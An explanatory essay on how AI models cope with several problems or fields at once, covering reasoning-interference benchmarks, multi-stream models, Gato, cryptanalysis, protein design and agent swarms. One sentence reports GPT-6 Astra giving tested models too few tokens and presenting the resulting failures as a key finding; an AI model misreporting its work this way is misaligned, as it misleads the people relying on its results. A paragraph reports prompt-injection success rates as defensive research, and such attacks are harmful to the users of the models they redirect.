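Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConPress* what looks like the opposite of overthinking, in the same 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a second question cut the model's reasoning about the first by nearly half. The difficulty of the second question hardly mattered, since even "1+1=?" cut the reasoning by 43%. Adding a statement instead of a question cut it by only 15%. With eight questions the cut reached 67%, and accuracy declined gradually as questions were added.

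The two findings are compatible. An overlong chain of thought may still be too long after it is cut in half, and Pan and colleagues used harder problems for their token counts. But Deng and colleagues' result raises the possibility that models get some hard questions wrong in long prompts because they think about them too little.

On easier problems, models can do without much of that reasoning. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on its own shortened solutions, keeping only the correct ones. Given MATH500 one question at a time, the fine-tuned model wrote 2,661 tokens per question instead of 6,634, and its accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.0%. On the 2025 AIME, it wrote a third fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1%.

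Putting several questions in one prompt can even appear to help. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 up to fifteen questions at once from a range of tests. Its average accuracy rose from 74.98% with one question to 77.07% with fifteen, while its reasoning per question fell by three quarters. The gain is small enough to be chance, though a loss as large as the one on AIME, which was not among their tests, would have been obvious. All the questions in a prompt came from the same test, so a model could reuse a method that had worked on an earlier one. Srivastava and colleagues also found that models sometimes used up their whole token budget on a single question without answering, which counted as an error and made the one-question score look worse.

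### Can training remove the interference?

*R-Horizon* (2025) chains problems together so that a model has to solve them in order. For example, if the answer to the first problem is 12 and the second problem contains the number 7, the paper replaces the 7 with a variable defined as the first answer minus 5. A prompt counts as solved only if every answer in it is right.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of the problems from the 2025 AIME singly, but only 24.6% of the chains of five. Much of that fall is just multiplication. If each problem had the same 87.3% chance of success, independently of the others, the model would get all five right with probability

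$$0.873^5 \approx 0.51.$$

The rest of the drop, from about 51% to 24.6%, is a sign of interference. Most of the mistakes were errors within a problem, as in REST, and relatively few came from copying numbers from one problem to the next.

The researchers then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. Before this training, it solved 11.8% of chains of eight MATH500 problems. Training on single problems lowered that to 8.4%, but training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. After the training on chains, the model solved 94.6% of single problems, so it would solve all eight in a chain about 64% of the time if its results on them were independent. Most of the interference on these chains therefore came from how the model had learned to work rather than from a fixed limit of the network.

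Training reduced interference less on harder problems. The best trained version solved 11.9% of pairs from the 2025 AIME. It solved 48.8% of single problems, so without interference it should have solved about 24% of the pairs.

### Side tasks and tangled problems in newer models

REST tested models from 2025 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Some tests from 2026 still find interference, mostly in smaller models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) gave open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters several independent mathematics problems in one context, and accuracy declined on the later problems. The researchers suspect that earlier reasoning in the context disrupts the model's attention, and they propose letting models clear their context partway through a chain of thought. Doing so would make a model less likely to notice a connection between problems.

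Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested lighter loads on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to solve a problem while remembering three words, counting occurrences of a keyword or doing arithmetic. Counting the keyword lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 88.3% to 82.2%, while remembering the words made no difference. On analogies, all three side tasks lowered accuracy, by up to 6.5 percentage points.

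Models did far worse when the sentences of different problems were mixed together. Gupta and colleagues gave models one mathematics problem to answer, surrounded by others to ignore. The models averaged 89.5% when every problem was intact, 76.3% when the sentences within each problem were shuffled, and 55.1% when the sentences from all the problems were mixed together. The models could handle other problems nearby, but they had trouble working out which facts belonged together. A person who receives news of several crises in a single stream of messages has the same difficulty.

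*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) came closest to the experiments that psychologists use to study divided attention. Its main task was to count identical items, such as a row of letters separated by commas. This is awkward for a model because it cannot match a note made halfway through to a place in the row when all the items are alike. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave the exact number up to 89 items and failed beyond that.

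Dai and Fan then placed a second task in front of the row. When Claude Sonnet 5 also had to follow a chain of pointers, each leading to the next, its counting limit fell to 67% of its level on the counting task alone. Control texts of similar length left the limit at 90% or more. When the second task was to recolour a grid according to a rule, the model kept its count but got the grid right only 65% of the time. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same grid task reduced the counting limit to 81%, which Dai and Fan could not clearly distinguish from the 91% for a control text. A third task, with a rule for a single row, had no effect on either model beyond that of the controls. Two models from 2026 therefore show some interference between tasks, but this depends on which tasks are paired, and Dai and Fan call their evidence limited.

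*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), a study of how models forget formatting instructions, reports a larger drop. o4-mini solved 93% of GSM8K problems when given each alone, but only 27% when three were chained together and it also had to obey a formatting rule. In REST, the same model scored 93.25% with three GSM8K questions in a prompt. Putting three easy questions in one prompt is therefore not enough to cause such a large drop, and most of it must come from the formatting rule, the chaining or the scoring.

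### Mixed fields and long lists of rules

The questions in a REST prompt all come from one test. A strategist would care more about a model that can move between fields. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) tests this ability with prompts that each join two to thirteen smaller problems from areas such as programming, mathematics, web research and data analysis. The answer to one problem may supply a constant in a later integral, and the final answer depends on all of them. The models could run code and search the web.

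The three models tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved an average of 33.3% of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 solved 43.3%. These scores could arise without any interference between the parts of a prompt, so they are not clear evidence that models struggle to combine fields. A model that solves each part 90% of the time will get all seven parts right in only 48% of attempts. Swayne also chose the prompts to be difficult, adding parts to any that the models could already solve. Some prompts were in a code that the model had to translate first, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to answer several of these. Across the three models, only 50 of the 90 responses contained a readable final answer. With 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 27% to 61%.

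Testing whether mixing fields itself adds difficulty would require giving the same models the same parts separately and multiplying the success rates, as R-Horizon did for mathematics. GPT-5.5 did complete 13 of these chains across several fields, each in one response.

A single task can also include many instructions. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to write text that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules covered details such as the number of paragraphs, words to include or avoid, and the exact opening. At 80 rules and above, no response from any model obeyed them all.

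Here too, the all-or-nothing score exaggerates the failure. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 rules in fewer than 2% of its responses, if the rules were independent. Counting the individual rules obeyed is a better way to measure overload. Eliav describes an earlier test of 20 models with up to 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models held steady up to some number of rules and then declined more sharply. This suggests a limit on how many requirements a model can handle together, although checking for a keyword takes much less reasoning than solving a problem.

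### What each column can see

In all these tests, the model has to write about one problem at a time. Su and colleagues' multi-stream models remove that restriction by adding a token to every column in each forward pass.

Suppose that one column receives a question, a second contains the solution and a third checks it. In row 40, the model writes a wrong number in the solution column. It writes the checking column's token in the same pass, so that token cannot reflect the error. In row 41, the model can respond to the wrong number by beginning an objection in the checking column. In row 42, it can respond to the first word of that objection by starting a correction in the solution column. Each token can depend on all earlier rows of every column, but not on the other tokens in its own row.

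Every column numbers its own tokens from zero, and an additional learned embedding tells the network which column a token belongs to. (To speed up training, Su and colleagues allow some columns to see others' tokens in the same row, which they consider harmless.)

People rarely leave records of reading, thinking and speaking at the same time, so the training examples are mostly artificial. Large models rewrite existing conversations into parallel columns or write whole tables row by row. Another model then checks the rewritten conversations and discards any in which a reply uses information that had not yet arrived.

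Multiverse instead splits a model's reasoning into isolated branches. At its fortieth token, a branch can draw only on the shared opening and its own 39 earlier tokens. When all the branches have finished, the model merges them and continues with their results in view. Until then, no branch can correct a mistake in another, but branches also can't interfere with each other, which would be an advantage for unrelated problems. The model has to learn when to branch and when to merge, which is unnecessary with a fixed set of columns.

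### Accuracy and speed with several columns

Su and colleagues first tested whether a model could begin solving a problem while still reading it. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, one on ordinary text and one on columns, and compared them on a logic test (LogicNLI), a reading test (SQuAD) and two sets of math problems.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, columns | Change in tokens written | Change in delay |
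|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.36% | 88.85% | −35% | −28% |
| MATH500 | 60.80% | 64.00% | −46% | −42% |
| LogicNLI | 62.00% | 63.55% | −36% | −19% |
| SQuAD | 75.10% | 74.74% | −65% | −43% |

Accuracy stayed about the same or rose, and the answers came sooner. But the model with columns also wrote much less, and the reduction in time was smaller than the reduction in tokens on every test, so shorter answers could account for all of the extra speed. The clearer benefit is that the model could start answering before the question ended, while the ordinary model first had to read the whole question, about 100 tokens for a typical MATH500 problem.

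A second experiment gives better evidence of parallel work. On the logic test, an ordinary model solved each problem and then checked its solution. The model with columns used one for solving and another for checking, and filled both while the question was still coming in. Its accuracy was 65.55%, against 65.15% for the ordinary model, and its delay was 41% shorter. This time it wrote only 11% fewer tokens, so most of the saving must have come from writing in two columns at once, which fitted about 3,777 tokens into about 2,455 rows. Checking still added some delay, since an ordinary model that skipped it took about a quarter less time than the model with columns, but scored 62.00%.

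Su and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ten columns: one for input, one for the reply and eight for internal thoughts with different roles. They gave it everyday situations in which a careful reader would notice some concern, such as a medical risk. In 44% of them, the internal columns contained a relevant concern that the reply left out. The figure was 6% for the original model, which had a single hidden chain of thought. Extra columns evidently let a model pursue considerations it would otherwise have passed over.

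Columns may also help a model keep different material separate, which was the difficulty with Gupta and colleagues' tangled problems. Su and colleagues tested this with prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model is reading. In one set of tests, the attacks succeeded 80.69% of the time against an ordinary version of a 4-billion-parameter model and 41.91% of the time against a version with separate columns. The model had no special training against such attacks. The version with columns seems to have been better at distinguishing its instructions from other text, and a model with a different problem in each column would need a similar ability.

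None of these experiments puts different problems in different columns. A direct test would give each of four AIME questions its own column and compare the accuracy with that of a REST prompt and of four separate instances. In principle, the columns would finish in as many passes as the longest solution takes, while a single chain of thought would take the sum of all four. But the columns might interfere with one another more than separate instances do, because each column can draw on all the others. Su and colleagues suggest partly isolating columns to control what each can access. Their models are small and had few training examples, and the researchers expect less benefit for inherently sequential tasks such as writing a proof. However, four unrelated proofs could still proceed side by side, even if each one is sequential.

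## One model working in many fields

An AI system can reason in several fields only if it has knowledge of each. Developers can train a separate network for each field or a single network on all of them. In 2022, the AI company DeepMind tested the single-network approach with Gato, which learned 604 tasks with one set of weights. Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

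### Words, pictures and joint movements in one sequence

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) fitted such different data into one network by turning all of it into tokens. Text became pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999. Button presses became whole numbers below 1,024. The researchers squeezed continuous values, such as the torque on a robot's joint, into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. A torque squeezed to 0.5, for example, becomes token 32,768. They split images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network converted each square into a list of numbers.

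A game then becomes a row of tokens: what the agent observes, a separator, what it does, what it observes next, and so on. Gato learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, but was scored only on its predictions of text and actions. Software converts the predicted action tokens back into robot movements.

Several tasks can look identical at the start, so Gato normally receives a demonstration of the one it has to do. Its context holds only 1,024 tokens, and each running copy works on one task at a time. Although Gato knows how to do many tasks, it is not evidence that a model can do several at once.

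Gato learned its control tasks mostly from recordings of specialist agents. Reed and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's level, and Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Those tasks cover far fewer than 604 fields, since one simulator of three-dimensional worlds, DM Lab, supplied 254 of the training tasks. The number of tasks passed also depends on the threshold. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato passed 50% on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three.

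### Do the tasks help each other?

Sharing weights across tasks can help when learning one task makes another easier, but it can hurt when tasks compete for the network's limited capacity. This competition happens during training, whereas problems in one prompt interfere with each other when the model is used.

To measure transfer between tasks, Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from training. They trained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of the remaining data, then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of a withheld task. For swinging up a pole on a cart and for an assembly task with a robot arm, training on all the remaining data worked best, ahead of training only on similar tasks. Training only on text and images didn't help with the pole task and worsened performance on the assembly task. For collecting apples in DM Lab, training on other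 DM Lab tasks was enough to get close to the maximum score, but training on text and images also helped, perhaps because the simulated scenes look fairly natural. For an Atari boxing game, a network with random initial weights did better than any of the pretrained ones, including the one trained on other Atari games.

Transfer was strongest between closely related tasks. In all of Gato's original block-stacking data, the robot put a red block on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

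As a generalist, Gato also played Atari games less well than a specialist. A network with Gato's design, trained only on 51 of these games, beat the average human at 44 of them, whereas Gato did so at 23. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better, since they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. But the 51 games also made up less than a tenth of Gato's training data, so limited training on them may explain some of the gap.

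*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not fully benefit from shared training. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) instead adapted a model that had already learned from text and images, and the result matched or beat some specialists. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That was better than most systems built specifically to control robots.

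### What the "experts" in a model do

Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary network, each layer applies all its weights to every token. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral, an open model that the French company Mistral released in 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts in each, and the router picks two. If $h$ is the hidden state entering the experts, $E_i(h)$ the output of expert $i$, $r_i$ the router's score for it and $S$ the pair with the highest scores, the combined output is

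$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the two experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer adds their outputs in that proportion and passes on a single hidden state. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and eight experts.

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model handles one token at a time within one layer, and its output is immediately combined with the other expert's. It never carries an argument from one step to the next, so it cannot be right or wrong about a question independently, as a line of reasoning can. The experts are therefore unlike the panel their name suggests, on which a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer each think about their own question. They also don't necessarily divide the work by subject. Mixtral's developers found that the router sent biology abstracts and philosophy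 papers to much the same experts, and that its choices had more to do with form, such as the indentation in computer code.

The design gives a model more room for knowledge for a given amount of computation. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. When a server handles many conversations together, different experts may well be processing different subjects at the same moment, but each conversation is a separate instance of the model.

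### Breaking a signature scheme

Current general models can do original work in specialised fields. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says that an international team, including Leiden researchers, designed HAWK to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

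HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but had left open whether one could be found efficiently. Claude Mythos Preview found one. For the small HAWK-256 keys, the expected computation needed to recover the secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

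The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the project. Several agents worked together, and two of them, running on the same weights, examined the decisive idea in separate lines of reasoning. The first dismissed it as infeasible, but the second later found a way to make it work.

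The same model also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the two results as very different in area and quality. The HAWK attack was also easier to check, because it can be run from start to finish. The AES attack would take far too much computation to run, and two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident in a result the model had found in a week. An owner whose model works in twenty fields may have trouble finding people who can check its results in all of them.

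### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape influences what it can attach to. Designing a protein means finding a suitable shape and a sequence of amino acids that folds into it. Biologists normally use specialised AI models for both steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a general model that can do much of this work by reasoning and writing code.

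In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the binding sites marked, and wrote code to generate shapes for small proteins intended to bind there. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed the sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound to their targets. Of those 35, 18 bound to a single target, and only one bound to another target.

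GPT-6.2 also proposed sequences itself. When it wrote new sequences for small proteins already known to bind, 75 of 88 worked for one target but only 8 of 59 for another. For three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 sequences worked.

Computer tests showed even wider differences within this one field. GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how a small molecule fits into a protein about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for a specialised model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. But an internal OpenAI model averaged only 0.38 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

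### The work of a research group

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning experiments. In the first round, in October 2026, it tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards that Epoch applies to its employees, using a list of requirements for each task. If a model met every requirement, Epoch could hand the task over to it.

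*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing it was sensible for finding out what remains to be automated, but it lowered the average.

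*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests in November, again on six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. Breaking HAWK did not require the same skills, because the goal was clear from the start and the agents could run an attack to see whether it worked.

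### Does knowledge from distant fields meet?

A network could do all of this and still keep its knowledge of each field separate, like articles in an encyclopedia. Combining that knowledge would mean solving a problem that requires two fields at once. The chained problems in Swayne's Relay-Bench do not quite test this, because two specialists could solve them by sending each other their answers.

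The protein work comes closest to showing one model using many fields at once. OpenAI says the models' written reasoning and code draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, as Claude's false account of how it did addition showed. The code is better evidence because it generated the shapes, so any geometry or chemistry in it contributed directly to the result. The researchers could also ask an internal model in plain English for a certain number of coils or strands, and it followed these instructions almost perfectly.

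Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce protein data from their training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. However, GPT-6.2 wrote two sequences for one new shape, and both showed signs of binding even though they differed from each other at 44 positions, which simple copying is unlikely to produce. Still, the sciences involved are closely related, and many biochemists learn all of them.

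The business professor Ethan Mollick gives a more varied example in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and worked out prices and a marketing plan. The project combines sales, local government and data processing, but it is a single example with no comparison.

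A cleaner experiment would use a problem that requires knowledge from two distant fields. One instance would get all the material, while two other instances would each get the material from one field. If only the single instance solved the problem, that would be good evidence that having both fields in one context matters.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that we should expect such uneven results. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and calls intelligence more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Unlike "familiar" human intelligence, AI's is likely to be "strange" because AI has a different architecture and history. It is likely to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and brilliant insights with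 errors that few people would make. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that no single scale can rank such systems without arbitrary choices. Anyone who builds one has to divide ability into kinds of task, give each a weight and combine the scores, and another equally reasonable choice of weights may give a very different ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding test by 69.9% to 61.2%, while Carbon leads on a test of business tasks by 53.9% to 51.4%. If $w$ is the weight on coding, Fable's overall lead in percentage points is

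$$8.7w - 2.5(1 - w),$$

which is positive only if $w$ is above about 0.22. Someone who cares mostly about business tasks could fairly rank Carbon first. The choice of fields matters as well. The makers of GDPx, a test with 206 tasks in 11 fields, deliberately left out government and real estate because they expect frontier models to matter more elsewhere, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, explain.

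Abilities rise and fall together to some extent, which makes a single score somewhat useful, but they can improve at different rates. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on coding, up from its predecessor's 56.3%, and more than doubled its predecessor's 27.6% on RoboDojo, which tests robot control. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Epoch's index of overall capability gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, yet Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Their successors roughly tie on the index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. A single index can track progress over several years, but it is a poor guide to which of two closely matched models will do better in a given field.

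Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a single absurd mistake nor a single brilliant result settles whether an AI system has broad ability. The attack on HAWK, for instance, is no evidence that Claude could negotiate a treaty. Judging a system's range requires comparing it, in each field that matters, with the best people and specialised tools a rival could use there. How serious a weakness is depends on who is using the system. OpenAI could fill a gap in GPT-6.2's protein work with SolubleMPNN, and a government could use its own staff. An AI system acting for itself would have to find such help or do without it.

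## Separable and interdependent work: a gene atlas and a database program

An owner who wants a model to work on more questions at once can start more instances, but how much that helps depends on how the questions are connected. In one project from 2026, nearly 2,000 agents each studied the effects of a different gene. In another, hundreds of agents wrote a single database program.

### One gene for each agent

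The gene project used data from mice. Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, studied what happens in brain cells when a gene stops working. Their method disrupts genes in many cells and measures the activity of the other genes in each cell. They covered 1,947 disease-associated genes and more than 7.7 million cells.

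These measurements show what changed in the cells, but not why. To explain a change, a biologist has to see which cell types reacted and search the literature for anything that might connect the gene to the reaction, then repeat this for the next gene.

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes how the company worked with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research to give this work to agents. The title slightly overstates the number of agents, which EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) puts at 1,946. All the agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. As IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) explains, each agent took one disrupted gene, analysed how the cells responded, searched the literature and proposed a biological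 explanation.

No agent needed another's report to write its own. The researchers then merged the reports into what they call a reasoning atlas, which links genes, changes in cells, published papers and possible mechanisms. Every report answers the same kind of question, so merging can consist largely of connecting entries that mention the same gene, cell type or mechanism.

The analysis and merging took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimates that a person going through the genes and papers one at a time would need months to a year, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*. Nobody timed a person doing it, but the estimate is plausible. If all the agents had worked for the full 32 minutes, their combined working time would have been

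$$1{,}946 \times 32 \text{ minutes} \approx 1{,}038 \text{ hours},$$

or 26 weeks at 40 hours a week. So an agent need not have been much faster than a person. Dividing the work among nearly 2,000 agents could account for most of the speed, although many of them probably finished early.

menow.fr's *Des milliers d'agents IA analysent des cellules de cerveau de souris* separates the production of data from its interpretation and from the testing of explanations. The 32 minutes cover only the interpretation. PerturbAI had spent months producing the data, and no number of extra agents makes a mouse grow faster.

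### Two leads and a blind comparison

One of the leads concerns the gene *Dctn1*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* explains that faults in this gene are associated with Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease that can cause symptoms like those of Parkinson's. In the mouse data, disrupting *Dctn1* raised the activity of genes that cells use to make cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research suggesting that cells may make more cholesterol when they have trouble transporting it internally. Biologists would now have to test whether a faulty *Dctn1* disturbs the distribution of cholesterol in neurons and whether that contributes to the disease, and a result in mice may not hold in people.

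The other lead involves two genes, *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, which work together to regulate cell growth and metabolism. In some neurons of the cerebellum, disrupting *Tsc2* changed the activity of several genes involved in communication between neurons more than disrupting *Tsc1* did, although their shared role suggests that losing either would have much the same effect. The difference may help researchers understand the brain abnormalities in tuberous sclerosis, a disease that faults in either gene can cause.

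An agent could find the *Dctn1* lead from its own gene and the literature, but the *Tsc* lead requires comparing the results for two genes. The 1,947 genes form about 1.9 million pairs, and agents working alone compare none of them. An atlas lets people or other agents make those comparisons afterwards.

The researchers also gave the work to a single agent, which cited 11 references on the largest workload. The many agents together cited more than 700. The number of citations is a poor measure of quality, because a thousand agents that each cite one paper can produce a long list. Still, an agent that cites 11 papers for a large set of genes has probably not looked for an explanation of most of them.

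Expert opinion is somewhat better evidence. Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had produced each one. EconoTimes reports that they preferred the many agents' version in 45 of 60 judgements (75%) and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. They considered factors such as novelty, supporting evidence and whether a lead deserved priority. They did not establish whether the explanations were true, and a well-referenced report can make a wrong mechanism look convincing. The 60 judgements are also not all independent, because they cover only 20 pairs.

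The partners were testing their own system, and their organisations overlap. OpenAI's *Decoding Biological Intelligence* (2026) describes the neuroscientist Xin Jin as both a professor at Scripps Research and a co-founder of PerturbAI.

### A database from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described giving agents a job that is much harder to divide. They had to write their own version of SQLite, a program that stores information in tables and answers queries about it. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, explains that the agents worked from SQLite's 835-page manual and wrote in the programming language Rust. They had no access to the internet, to SQLite itself or to its source code, though the models had very likely seen the code in training, since it is public. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) adds that the new program had to be compatible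 with SQLite's storage format.

The parts of a database program have to work together. One part reads a query, another works out how to answer it, and others fetch the data and compare values. Suppose the agent writing one part represents a missing value with a special code, while the agent writing another uses empty text. Each part may pass its own tests, but a query that uses both will give wrong answers.

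Cursor's agents are either planners, which never write code, or workers, which never plan. Planners split a goal into pieces and delegate them, and the splitting continues until the pieces are small enough for workers to carry out. The plan is therefore a tree with the overall goal at its root.

Lin argues that this arrangement helps mainly by reducing what each agent must keep in its context. A single agent has to remember the overall goal and its place in the plan while handling the details of the current piece, and over a long job it tends either to lose track of the goal or to do the piece badly. With separate roles, a worker can devote its whole context to one narrow piece, and a planner's context never fills up with code. Lin suspects that this matters more than having many agents working at once.

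The two roles can also use different models, which makes a large team much cheaper. The job cost $10,565 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both roles, but $1,339 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker. The workers accounted for only $411 of that smaller total. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so most of the reasoning in such a team can come from a cheap model if a better one has already made the difficult decisions.

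### When two planners design the same part

An older version of Cursor's system had struggled with the same job. Its worst problem was what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners, unaware of each other, built the same thing in different ways in different parts of the program. In one run, the old system produced 54 packages of code, including three separate ones for SQL, the language of the queries.

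Cursor dealt with this by changing the planners' instructions. A planner must now make design decisions itself instead of leaving them to the agents below it, and it must not delegate two pieces of work that require deciding the same question. In the missing-value example, the planner would choose one representation and give it to both workers.

Some planners knew about each other but still disagreed, and they kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Ordinary merging software can combine two edits but cannot settle a disagreement about design, so Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document that records it, and the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, checks the reference. When planners unknowingly contradict each other, a reconciler merges their documents, and the references identify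 the code that has to change.

The compiler also helps agents change core parts of the program. An agent may make such a change outside its own piece if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old design then fails to compile. The agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt their pieces, so the first agent doesn't need to know in advance which agents will be affected.

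When two workers edited the same file, they tended to overwrite each other's work or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Workers can also flag files that have grown too large, where conflicts are most common. The system then blocks changes to a flagged file until another agent has split it.

Every agent also receives the index of a folder called the Field Guide when it starts. Agents write the guide themselves, within a line limit, to pass on discoveries that would save later agents time. Other agents review the work. Some see everything a worker wrote, some only its output and some only the finished code, because reviewers with different information tend to catch different mistakes.

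### The old system against the new

Lin compared the two systems by running both with the same models and time limit. Each system's score was the share of queries it answered correctly in sqllogictest, a collection of millions of queries with known results. The agents were not told the test existed, and people at Cursor checked the code afterwards for shortcuts.

There were four combinations of models, and the new system did better with each. After four hours, it scored between 73% and 85%, while the old one ranged from 11% to 77%. All four runs of the new system eventually reached 100%. The difference was most dramatic when xAI's Grok 4.5 filled both roles:

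| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |
| Score after four hours | none (paused before two hours) | 80% |

The old system had more conflicts than changes, and the conflicts were accelerating when Cursor paused the run. Someone judging by activity would still have preferred it, because it made about 70 times as many changes as the new system. Cursor had built new software for recording changes that has handled peaks of about 1,000 a second. In this run, the new system made about 1,000 changes in two hours.

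Poor coordination made the old system's code longer even when the system eventually got the answers right. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, both versions passed the whole test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

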